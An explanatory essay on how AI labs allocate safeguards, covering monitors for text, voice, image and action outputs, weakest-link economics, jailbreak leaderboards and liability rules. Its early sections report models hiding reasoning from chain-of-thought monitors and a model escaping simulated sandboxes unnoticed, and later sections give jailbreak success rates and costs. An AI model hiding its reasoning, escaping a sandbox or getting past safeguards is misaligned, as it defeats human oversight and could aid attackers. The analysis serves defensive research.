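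According to Ifeng Tech's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. These problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when told to, though this was still hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words.

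A jailbreak could exploit this ability by getting a model to give harmful help and keep the evidence out of its reasoning, so that the model's safety training and the reasoning monitor fail together. The institute's tests used explicit instructions and did not measure how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

Monitoring actions instead of reasoning has its own weaknesses. In another test, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all escapes that needed the most complex actions.

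OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some design changes help models reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect measures of monitorability.

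A lab that relies on such a monitor should therefore recalculate the monitor's value for each new model. In the running example, if a new model halved the protection from each unit of monitor spending, from $2,000 to $1,000, the highest acceptable ρ would fall from 0.63 to 0.26. An overlap of 0.4 would have been acceptable with the old model, but with the new one the lab should move the money back to the input channels.

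## What happens when a system has many kinds of output

One output monitor can cover every input channel if the system answers only in text. A system that also speaks, draws, makes video and acts through tools can cause harm through any of these outputs, and a monitor built for one may not work on another. For example, a text classifier can't judge a photograph, and an image classifier won't stop an agent from emptying a bank account.

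### Three exits in the running example

In the running example, whose numbers are all invented, the lab spent 27 of its 135 units on one monitor. This gave the monitor a break cost of $54,000 and left every input channel at $80,000. If an attacker has to defeat an input channel and the monitor one after the other, an attack costs $134,000, compared with $100,000 without a monitor.

Now suppose the system has three types of output and each needs its own monitor. If a unit still adds $2,000 to the monitor that receives it, giving each monitor nine units brings each one to $18,000. An attack then costs $98,000, so the lab would do slightly better without any monitors.

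| Types of output | Units for each monitor | Break cost of each monitor | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | $54,000 | $134,000 |
| 2 | 13.5 | $27,000 | $107,000 |
| 3 | 9 | $18,000 | $98,000 |
| 4 | 6.75 | $13,500 | $93,500 |

The outputs now have a weakest link of their own, and spending more on them lowers total protection. Bringing all three monitors to $54,000 would take 81 units and leave only $40,000 of protection on each input, for a total of $94,000. This is because raising protection by $1,000 takes 1.35 units across all the input channels but 1.5 units across the three monitors. Monitors are worth buying only if raising their protection takes fewer units than raising that of the inputs.

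Sharing a monitor between exits can shift the advantage back to the defender. Suppose the lab transcribes speech and uses one classifier for both text and transcripts, so that raising the cost of attacking each of those two exits by $1,000 takes 0.6 units in total instead of 1. Images take another 0.5, for a total of 1.1 units. The 27 units then add about $24,500 to the cost of attacking each exit, and an attack costs $104,500.

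The example assumes that any kind of output can carry a harmful result. That is realistic for dangerous knowledge, which a system could type, read aloud or draw. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI asked two image models to write their reasoning and answers to biology and cybersecurity questions inside a picture. Neither model reached OpenAI's "High" capability threshold, but the company still applies a biological safety policy to every input and output image. Other harms require a specific kind of output. A faked photograph has to be an image and a fraudulent payment has to be an action, so strengthening the text monitor does nothing about either.

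A reply can also use several types of output at once. Three types allow four combinations of two or more, and separate monitors would each check only part of the reply. ChatGPT's voice mode already shows visual cards during a conversation, so a lab with such a product has a reason to check the audio and visuals together.

### Speech leaves little time to check

In the original ChatGPT Voice, one model transcribed the user's speech, another wrote a reply and a third read it aloud. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) calls the responses "slow and stilted", but the design had a safety advantage. The reply existed as text before anyone heard it, so a text monitor could check it first.

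GPT-4o replaced the chain with a single network that takes in and produces sound. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the model responded to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person. If each reply had to wait one second for a filter, the average response would have taken about four times as long.

OpenAI ran its existing text classifier on transcripts of both the user's speech and the model's, and blocked output in some high-severity categories. An additional check for erotic and violent speech used only the transcript of the request. Safety training carried over well from text to speech. On OpenAI's tests, the model avoided unsafe answers 99% of the time in text and 100% in speech, and avoided unnecessary refusals 89% of the time in text and 91% in speech. But testers saw signs that background noise, poor recordings and interruptions made the model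 less safe.

A transcript leaves out the voice itself. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o began to imitate the person talking to it. OpenAI therefore restricted the model to preset voices and added a separate classifier that checked the voice as the model spoke and cut off the output if it did not match. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 96% in English and 95% in other languages.

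A classifier with high precision in a test can still raise many false alarms in use. If half of the English test conversations contained a deviation, a precision of 96% would imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the normal ones. If only one in 1,000 real conversations contained a deviation, it would raise about 42 false alarms for each correct one.

OpenAI released a newer voice model, GPT-Live, in July 2026. It listens and speaks at the same time, and decides many times a second whether to talk, pause, interrupt or use a tool. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says that the system checks inputs and outputs during the conversation. If it detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help on the screen or end the call.

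These safeguards can act while the model is speaking, so the listener may hear part of a harmful reply before they stop it. If the model speaks at 150 words a minute, a monitor that runs two seconds behind lets five words through. Those words could be enough to deceive someone if they are spoken in a voice copied without permission, though they would probably be useless as part of a long set of instructions.

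The GPT-Live card gives no catch rate or delay for the monitor, but it does report how safely the model itself answers difficult prompts, some from real users and some synthetic. Higher scores mean safer answers, and the older model is the one used in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode.

| Subject | Real prompts, older model | Real prompts, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts, older model | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 |
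|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the results probably overstate the improvement. The older model remained available at launch because GPT-Live did not yet support video or screen sharing during a call. An attacker could still choose that older model, which scored 0.74 on illicit behaviour. A lab that strengthens one version of a product has to count the old version as a separate route of attack until it is withdrawn.

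GPT-Live's design recovers some time for checking. It passes harder questions to a stronger model (GPT-5.5 at launch), whose safeguards apply to the delegated work, and can keep talking while it waits. Most of the dangerous knowledge probably comes from the stronger model, so a monitor could check that model's answer during the wait. The connection between the two models also needs protection. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers exploited the interaction between agents that each had strong controls.

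Checking the voice may become harder as the product spreads. ChatGPT offers nine preset voices, but OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced custom voices and telephone support for outside developers in September 2026. A classifier can still compare the speech with the voice a developer registered, but somebody has to check beforehand that the person with that voice agreed to its use, because the classifier can't tell.

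### Images have to be understood

An image generator gives the lab more time to run checks, because users already wait for the picture. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, a language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies. A second model, which reasons about both text and images, then checks the inputs and the finished picture, as in Images 2.0. The system analyses uploaded pictures together with the edit instructions, because an ordinary photograph and an ordinary-sounding edit can produce a sexual deepfake when combined.

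OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. These are the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of its two models. The last column is calculated from the two before it, on the assumption that every blocked request would have produced an unsafe image.

| Subject | Safe image produced | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Share of unsafe results stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
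| All subjects | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

The system was weakest on wrongdoing, the subject closest to the misuse that the lab in the running example worries about most. One likely reason is that nudity is visible in the picture, while a diagram's usefulness to a criminal depends on what it explains. The percentages are consistent with seven unsafe images from 245 prompts, so the estimate for this subject is rough.

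The other new model, Flare, showed unsafe images for 1.41% of all prompts, and the previous version, Images 2.0, for 1.64%. Neither new model differed significantly from Images 2.0 on this measure. The card gives no false refusal rate or delay. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has since added cards for ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1, so the figures for Images 2.5 and GPT-Live-1 no longer describe the latest versions.

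As a rough estimate of the break cost, an attacker who wrote prompts like OpenAI's would need about 92 prompts on average to get one unsafe image of any kind, or 35 to get one related to wrongdoing. The attacker would probably need fewer if they learned from each refusal, but might need far more if they wanted one particular image.

Even a low rate of false refusals matters because the number of images is so large. OpenAI says it generates more than 3 billion images a week, or about 5,000 a second, according to The Next Web. If the monitor wrongly blocked 0.05% of them, users would lose about 1.5 million harmless images a week. People could review only a tiny sample. OpenAI also added a mode in Images 2.0 that searches the web and generates several images from one prompt, so a single request can give the monitor more to check.

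Such a monitor depends on how reliably models interpret pictures. In 2024, OpenAI found that GPT-4o often misread text in scientific figures and often made errors with complex, multi-panel figures. A monitor with the same weakness would struggle to judge a technical diagram. Monitors have probably improved since then. OpenAI found that, on a set of test images, its 2026 image monitor had precision and recall (the share of violations it caught) comparable to those of its live monitors for biological risks in text. The card doesn't give the rates, so an outsider can't tell how much dangerous content either kind of monitor would miss.

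Video adds a choice about how many frames to check. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames. If the monitor checks one frame a second, a harmful scene that lasts half a second has an even chance of falling between two checks. Checking every frame avoids this but takes 24 times as much computing and gives the monitor more chances to flag a harmless frame. If it wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless frames, with each error independent of the others, it would block about 11% of harmless clips, compared with 0.5% when checking only ten frames. The real difference would be smaller because the monitor would tend to judge similar neighbouring frames the same way.

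Even a perfect check of every frame would miss some harm. Each frame of a video demonstrating a dangerous procedure may look ordinary on its own, and a faked speech by a politician depends on the picture and soundtrack together. A video monitor therefore has to analyze the whole clip and its sound, which makes it harder to build than an image monitor run on each frame.

### Actions can be limited without judging them

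A late check allows more harm from actions than from speech. A monitor that runs two seconds behind lets out five spoken words, but it lets an entire bank transfer go through. The check on an irreversible action therefore has to finish before the system acts.

Actions are easier to check than text or images. An agent acts by calling a named tool with particular inputs, such as a recipient, an amount or a file. Ordinary software can compare these with a list of what the agent is allowed to do. It can refuse payments above $50 or emails to strangers, whatever the agent's reason for sending them. No similar list can separate safe pictures from harmful ones, because almost every picture is new and the harm depends on what it shows.

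GPT-Live uses a limit of this kind. OpenAI describes the cybersecurity risk from the voice model itself as "highly constrained", because the model can't execute code and has little access to tools except through the models it delegates to. The company plans to review its safeguards before it adds more tools. Such a limit protects against requests whether they are typed, spoken or shown in an image, and it requires no classifier.

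In the running example, suppose the three exits are text, images and actions, and permissions make the harmful actions impossible at no cost. The 27 units then have to cover only text and images. The amount each monitor adds to the cost of an attack rises from $18,000 to $27,000, which brings the total from $98,000 to $107,000 and makes monitors worth buying again. The drawback is that the product does less.

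Permissions don't help when the harm lies in the content of an allowed action. An agent allowed to email a user's colleagues can send them a fraudulent invoice, and an agent allowed to run code can run harmful code. The lab then needs a monitor that can interpret the email or the program, just as it would for a text answer.

Sun and colleagues propose measuring a system's freedom by the entropy of its allowed actions, which depends on how many there are and how evenly likely they are. With n equally likely actions, the entropy is log₂ n, so cutting 64 actions to 8 reduces it from 6 bits to 3. The measure doesn't account for how harmful each action is, so removing a weather lookup counts as much as removing the power to delete files. A lab would do better to remove the most dangerous permissions first, even if the entropy barely changes.

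They also recommend compartmentalisation, which limits each component's privileges so that an attacker who takes over one cannot use it to reach the rest. As a last resort, they suggest a circuit breaker that shuts the system down when a measure of danger passes a threshold. Both can contain an attack that a content monitor missed, but the circuit breaker works only if its measure of danger is reliable.

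#### When to ask the user

Instead of forbidding an action, the system can ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on user confirmations during computer use and on avoiding accidental destruction of data. How often to ask depends on what an interruption costs. Let q be the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss it would cause, a the chance that the user notices the problem, and c the cost of interrupting. Asking is worthwhile when

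q × a × L > c.

Suppose an interruption costs the user 10 cents of time and the user notices half of all problems. The system should then ask about an action that could lose $1,000 if the chance of harm is above 1 in 5,000, and about one that could lose $1 only if the chance is above 1 in 5. Asking too often may lower the share of problems users notice, a, because people stop reading the messages. If users noticed only 5% of problems, the threshold for the $1,000 action would rise to 1 in 500, and the system would have to either let a greater number of risky actions through unchecked or accept interruptions that do little good.

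Asking the user to confirm an action helps when an agent makes a mistake or follows instructions hidden in a web page, but not when the user is the attacker, who will just approve it. A lab needs permissions that the user can't change, or a check by someone else, to guard against deliberate misuse.

Automatic checks cause delays as well. If an agent takes 200 steps and a filter spends 1–3 seconds on each, the task takes 3 to 10 minutes longer. Checking only the five steps that cannot be undone adds 5 to 15 seconds. The lab can have fewer irreversible steps by moving deleted files to a recycling folder or holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. This gives a slower monitor, or the user, time to intervene while the agent continues with other work. A delay would not suit a trade that has to happen immediately.

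### Harm that builds up over many outputs

Some harms build up over many outputs. An AI companion that flatters a lonely user every day may make the user dependent on it, even though each reply is harmless by itself. Break cost doesn't apply because nobody has attacked the system, and a monitor that checks one reply at a time has nothing to block.

Short tests can miss such effects too. Before releasing GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI tested how much it influenced the political opinions of more than 3,800 people in the US. The model's audio clips changed opinions 78% as much as clips by people did, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with people. A week later, the effect had almost disappeared. This is reassuring about a single conversation but doesn't show what months of daily use would do.

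In later tests, OpenAI tried to come closer to the conditions of long use. For GPT-5.1, it used very long conversations that already contained bad replies from earlier models, and measured how often problems occurred among real users. With GPT-Live, it began longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance. Emotional reliance was the only subject in the table on which GPT-Live-1 scored lower than the older model with real prompts, though the difference was not statistically significant.

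Looking at many outputs together can reveal a pattern that is invisible in each. Suppose a monitor gives every reply a score, and slow manipulation raises the average score by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual size of the variation between replies. If the variation is random, the average over n replies stands out by

0.1 × √n standard errors,

where a standard error is the typical random variation in the average itself. After 400 replies the average stands out by 2 standard errors, which seems clear enough for one person. But about 2.3% of unaffected users would exceed that level by chance. OpenAI says that more than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features, and 2.3% of them is about 3.4 million people. A threshold of 5 standard errors would reduce the false alarms to about 43, but an affected user would typically reach it only after 2,500 replies.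 At 20 replies a day, that takes four months, and much of the harm may already have happened.

The same approach works better against some deliberate misuse, because the lab can combine evidence from different kinds of output. OpenAI adds its image monitor's findings to the other signals it uses to detect biological misuse. Human reviewers and models with advanced knowledge of biology examine possible cases, and the company sometimes suspends accounts. Someone who asks for part of a procedure in text and another part as a diagram could therefore attract attention even if each output passes its own check, unless they spread the requests over several accounts.

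Personal data can build up in a similar way. A user might mention their workplace in one conversation, their children's school in another and their holiday dates in a third. If the system stores all three, someone who gains access to its memory learns when the family's home will be empty, although no single reply revealed it. Sun and colleagues add that attackers can tamper with an agent's memory to change its later decisions, so the harm may appear long after the attack. A lab can reduce both risks by limiting what the system stores and for how long, which again requires no judgement about individual outputs. But storing less also leaves less evidence for detecting slow manipulation.

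## How far one lab's spending protects the public

Protection often depends on several parties with separate budgets, such as teams inside a lab, suppliers of model components, firms that build products on the model, and rival labs. Nobody can move money across these budgets to whichever channel needs it, and each party has a reason to free ride by leaving some of the work to others.

### When each channel has its own team

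Suppose four teams each own one input channel and pay for its safeguards themselves. In Varian's model of separate parties under a weakest link, team i chooses the effort xᵢ that maximises

P(min(x₁, …, xₙ))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ,

where vᵢ is what a safe system is worth to that team and cᵢ is its cost per unit of effort. Effort above the lowest level gains nothing, so each team matches the others, but only up to the point where P′(x)vᵢ = cᵢ. The team with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost reaches that point first and sets the level for everyone.

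To apply this to the running example, suppose that each team loses 1,000 units in a breach, and that the chance of a breach is e^(−b/20), where b is the lowest break cost in thousands of dollars. These numbers are invented too.

| Team | Units per $1,000 of break cost | Highest break cost the team would match |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.1 | $124,000 |
| Images | 0.25 | $106,000 |
| Audio | 0.5 | $92,000 |
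| Video | 0.5 | $92,000 |

At best, the teams each spend $92,000, which leaves a 1% chance of a breach. A manager who counted all four teams' costs and losses would have each spend $100,000, which would lower the chance to 0.7%. The gap is small because the teams care equally about safety. If the audio team lost only 200 units from a breach, perhaps because its bonuses depend on launch dates, it would stop at $60,000. The chance of a breach would rise to 5%, and the other teams could not lower it by protecting their own channels.

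The teams could also settle at any lower level. If everyone expects the others to stop at $30,000, no team gains by spending more. Varian shows that this problem disappears if the teams commit one after another and each can see the earlier commitments. The first team then has no reason to choose less than $92,000, because it knows the others will match that amount. A lab could therefore have its teams announce their targets in turn.

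Adding parties with different costs makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because each newcomer may have higher costs than anyone before. In the example, the text and image teams alone could reach $106,000. But identical parties can reach the best level for the group without a manager, no matter how many there are. Four teams with the audio team's costs would stop at $92,000, and a manager would choose the same level.

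Shared defences have a different problem, because under total effort the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest free ride. If four teams with equal stakes could each contribute to one output monitor, the team that paid for it would count only a quarter of the benefit. With the exponential formula above applied to total effort, that team would stop spending when the chance of a breach was four times what the group would want. A lab should therefore pay for shared defences from a central budget, even if it lets teams manage their own filters.

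Suppliers may have even less at stake than an internal team. If a breach costs the maker of a vision encoder 50 units, and its protection costs are the same as the image team's, it will stop spending at about $46,000. A firm that adds its own audio input to a lab's model is in a similar position. The lab can require a level of protection in the contract or pay for the extra work itself.

### Being safer than the next lab

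Rival labs may care less about the lowest level of protection among them than about not being the least protected. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) compares two games with this difference. In the weakest-link game, one party's low protection exposes everyone, while in the weakest-target game the attacker harms only the least protected party.

Both games let parties buy protection, which makes a successful attack less likely, or self-insurance, which reduces their own loss. In the weakest-link game, a small doubt about one party can make all of them give up on protection. If each has a 1% chance of dropping its safeguards, the chance that at least one does is about 4% with four parties and 39% with 50. Self-insurance then looks safer because its value doesn't depend on the other parties. For an AI lab, self-insurance might be money set aside for lawsuits, which would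 do nothing to prevent an attack.

In the simplest weakest-target game, an attack on the least protected party always succeeds. No level of protection is stable, because the least protected party wants to move slightly above the next one, and any party far above the lowest wants to save money. The parties therefore choose their levels at random. Suppose being the target costs a lab $10 million on average, insurance costs more, and full protection costs at least as much. With four labs, the formula in Grossklags and colleagues implies that each spends an average of $7.5 million on protection, or $30 million in total, and one of them still loses $10 million.

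A planner who counted only the labs' costs would leave one lab unprotected as a decoy and spend almost nothing on the rest. A decoy makes sense for a company with a spare computer, but not when it is an AI model that gives real help with a weapon, because most of the victims would be people outside the labs, whose losses the planner ignores. Spending that the economic model counts as waste can also benefit the public. In a second version of the economic model, protection lowers the chance that an attack on the weakest party succeeds. In that version, if protection costs no more than insurance, the only stable outcome without random choices is full protection by everyone, so rivalry between labs could help the public.

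How far one lab's spending protects the public depends on how much a lab suffers from being the easiest to attack. A lab that loses customers or has to pay damages has a strong reason to become safer than its rivals. A lab that loses nothing may remain the easiest to attack. The safer labs then escape blame for an attack, but the public is still exposed to the weakest model.

### What the weakest model costs to break

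*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* applies this argument to real models, since an attacker refused by one model is likely to try others. For the test, described in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,500 attack variants from known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 with the guidance of an experienced red-teamer.

The team ran every variant on a small sample of harmful requests and dropped those that failed on more than half. The survivors faced a second sample and then the full set of 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To count as universal, a variant had to succeed on at least 75% of a domain's requests. These were the results in July 2026:

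| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The dollar figures depend heavily on the method. The averages are the total spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which gives $24 for a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found were variations on the same idea. Allowing for this, Timm and colleagues estimate that the first cyber jailbreak would cost $206, or $954 if the attacker tested every candidate in full instead of screening them first. The ranking of the models stayed the same.

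The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, calculated from a search that found no working variant. If none of n random variants works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in n would. The limit therefore depends on how many variants FAR.AI tried, and it is almost the same for both strong models. This similarity does not show that the models are equally secure. The limit also applies only to attackers who search in the same way.

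The launch post says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every domain, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Better biology filters may explain why the report lists none. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests before the model began to answer, compared with at most 39% in any other domain.

The automated judge may also have missed some biology jailbreaks. In a check against human reviewers, it missed a third of the harmful biology answers. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. Across all domains, it missed 24% of harmful answers, so an attack that worked on 90% of requests would typically score about 69%. The true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows.

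The test assumed an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit and used only fixed attacks, which do not adapt to the model's responses. It covered only text answers from models without tools and did not measure whether those answers were accurate. Some attacks used images, but the technical report does not separate results by input type.

### Other attacks on the strong models

Attackers who adapt have broken models that passed this test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, using fixed attacks. But the AI Security Institute had developed one in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

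GPT-5.6 Sol has also been jailbroken. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) refer to a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks. The security company Penligent reports in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* that the AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks reported to it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models.

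Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after launch because of an alleged jailbreak for a narrow set of cyber tasks. A jailbreak that narrow would not have counted in FAR.AI's test. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence that some models are much easier to break than others, but weak evidence about how much a skilled attacker would need to spend to break the best ones.

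Newer models have since replaced several of those tested. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, which runs public red-teaming contests, gives success rates for single attempts in November 2026. Attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. In a contest that month with 24 models, the rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent and cost the same, an attacker would need on average about 333 tries on Terra and nine on Nemotron.

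Which lab is weakest can also change from one release to the next. In *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), the security company F5 ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in August, in agreement with FAR.AI. But F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* have a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, in third place. Newer models aren't always safer, though. FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 fixed the biology jailbreaks found in Grok 4.3 but was about as vulnerable or more so in the other four domains.

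### What a safer lab adds

Measuring the public's protection by the least secure model alone understates what a safe lab contributes, because models differ in how much they can help an attacker. Suppose model A would raise a group's chance of building a weapon by 10 percentage points and model B would raise it by 6. If B is easy to break, making A unbreakable reduces the increase from 10 points to 6. A's safeguards protect the public only from the help that A can give and B can't. If B's maker releases a model as capable as A six months later without better safeguards, that protection ends.

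The weakest alternative may be a model outside the leaderboard. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98–100% of the time in every domain tested, including biological threats. A public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked without changes. The added danger depends on how useful the model's answers would be, which these success rates do not measure.

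Rivals can also affect how much a careful lab is willing to spend. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a safety-focused company should not be alone in adopting the highest level of security against theft of its model's weights, partly because less safe companies are pressuring it to move quickly. The weakest-link game supports holding back only where the rivals' models are close substitutes. A lab whose model can do much more harm than theirs still has good reason to protect it.

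When models are close substitutes, a lab may protect the public more by helping the weakest lab than by spending more on its own defences. In the running example, 27 units raise all four of a lab's channels by $20,000. If a careful lab is already at $100,000 and its rival is at $20,000, spending those units on the careful lab leaves the public's minimum at $20,000, while spending them on the rival doubles it to $40,000. The careful lab would normally have no commercial reason to do this, but sharing a defence it has already developed could cost much less.

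Finding jailbreaks is closer to best shot, because one discovery can protect every lab that learns of it. This gives labs another reason to free ride, since each would like others to pay for the search. Labs also restrict what researchers can share. Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's leader, Gleave, write that the confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks don't clearly allow researchers to warn other affected companies. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks allows this.

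Researchers may struggle to report a problem to other labs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The article proposes an independent clearinghouse that would alert all affected labs and give them time to fix a flaw before publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an information-sharing agreement among its members. It has also proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and their ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

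### Due care or strict liability

The law can give weaker parties a reason to catch up. Varian concludes that a negligence rule is the right one for a weakest-link problem. Under that rule, a party pays for the harm from a failure only if it fell below a set level of due care, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

The problem with strict liability is that it gives the compensated party less reason to take precautions. Suppose a lab must compensate a firm that builds a voice product on its model for every loss from a breach. The firm then loses nothing when the system fails, so it has no reason to protect the audio input it controls. This may not matter if security depends on the total effort of both parties, because the lab can make up the difference. But if security depends on the weakest link, the attacker gets in through the audio input whatever the lab does.

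A due-care rule avoids this by giving both parties a target x*, the level of effort that is best for the two together, where (v₁ + v₂)P′(x*) = c₁ + c₂. If the second party meets the target and the first falls short, the first has to cover both parties' losses. Another unit of effort is then worth more than c₁ + c₂ to the first party and costs it only c₁, so it raises its effort to x*. Effort beyond x* adds no protection because the other party's level is then the lower of the two. The standard also helps the parties settle on the best of the many possible outcomes, since each knows what to expect from the other.

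The parties in Varian's model bear all the losses themselves, but a successful attack using an AI model mostly hurts people outside the labs. His finding that identical parties reach the best level therefore doesn't apply to identical labs. Suppose two labs offer equally capable models, and each spends 1.35 units to raise all its channels by $1,000, as in the running example. A breach costs each lab 1,000 units and the public 20,000, and its probability follows the same formula as before.

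| | Break cost at both labs | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Best the labs would reach by themselves | $72,000 | 2.7% |
| Best for the labs and the public together | $120,000 | 0.25% |

If the due-care standard is $120,000 and any lab below it is fully liable, meeting the standard costs a lab about 165 units, including its own expected loss. Falling just short costs about 216 units, so both labs comply.

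Strict liability could also work between a lab and the public, because most victims can do little to protect themselves, whether or not they expect compensation. If courts could trace each attack to one model and its maker could pay for the harm, the maker would have a strong reason not to be the easiest target. But an attacker might use several models, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. A mandatory standard is more useful for harm on that scale, provided that somebody checks the lab's compliance before an attack happens.

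### From a voluntary minimum to a legal one

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, resembles a standard of due care. It calls for "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" that stop known or easily discovered jailbreaks from reliably producing help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. It draws only on defences that other developers already use. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test most closely.

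Unlike a negligence rule, the standard carries no penalty. It is based on what the better labs already do, which may be less than the public needs. In the example with two labs, a standard based on existing practice would require $72,000 of protection instead of $120,000. FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum and plans to raise it over time.

The standard has no separate requirement for each type of input. A model would fail if a single image attack worked reliably, so the standard treats the inputs it tests as a weakest-link problem. But a developer could still pass with a weak audio channel if the test included few audio attacks. A legal standard could close this gap by requiring every channel to reach the same minimum break cost. Requiring an average break cost would not be enough, since three channels at $120,000 and one at $20,000 average $95,000, yet an attacker could break the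 model for $20,000.

A court or regulator would need an accepted way to measure protection before it could apply such a rule. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. The measure should include false refusals, because a lab could improve its score on a test that counts only successful attacks by blocking harmless requests too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that covers both.

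Liability can also discourage labs from learning about their own flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a record of known risks might help someone prove negligence, which gives a lab a reason to leave a jailbreak report unanswered. Removing liability would take away that reason, but also much of the pressure to improve. In April 2026, OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, but later withdrew its support. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start. A due-care standard could instead require labs to accept reports and fix serious flaws within a set time, so that ignoring a report would count as negligence.
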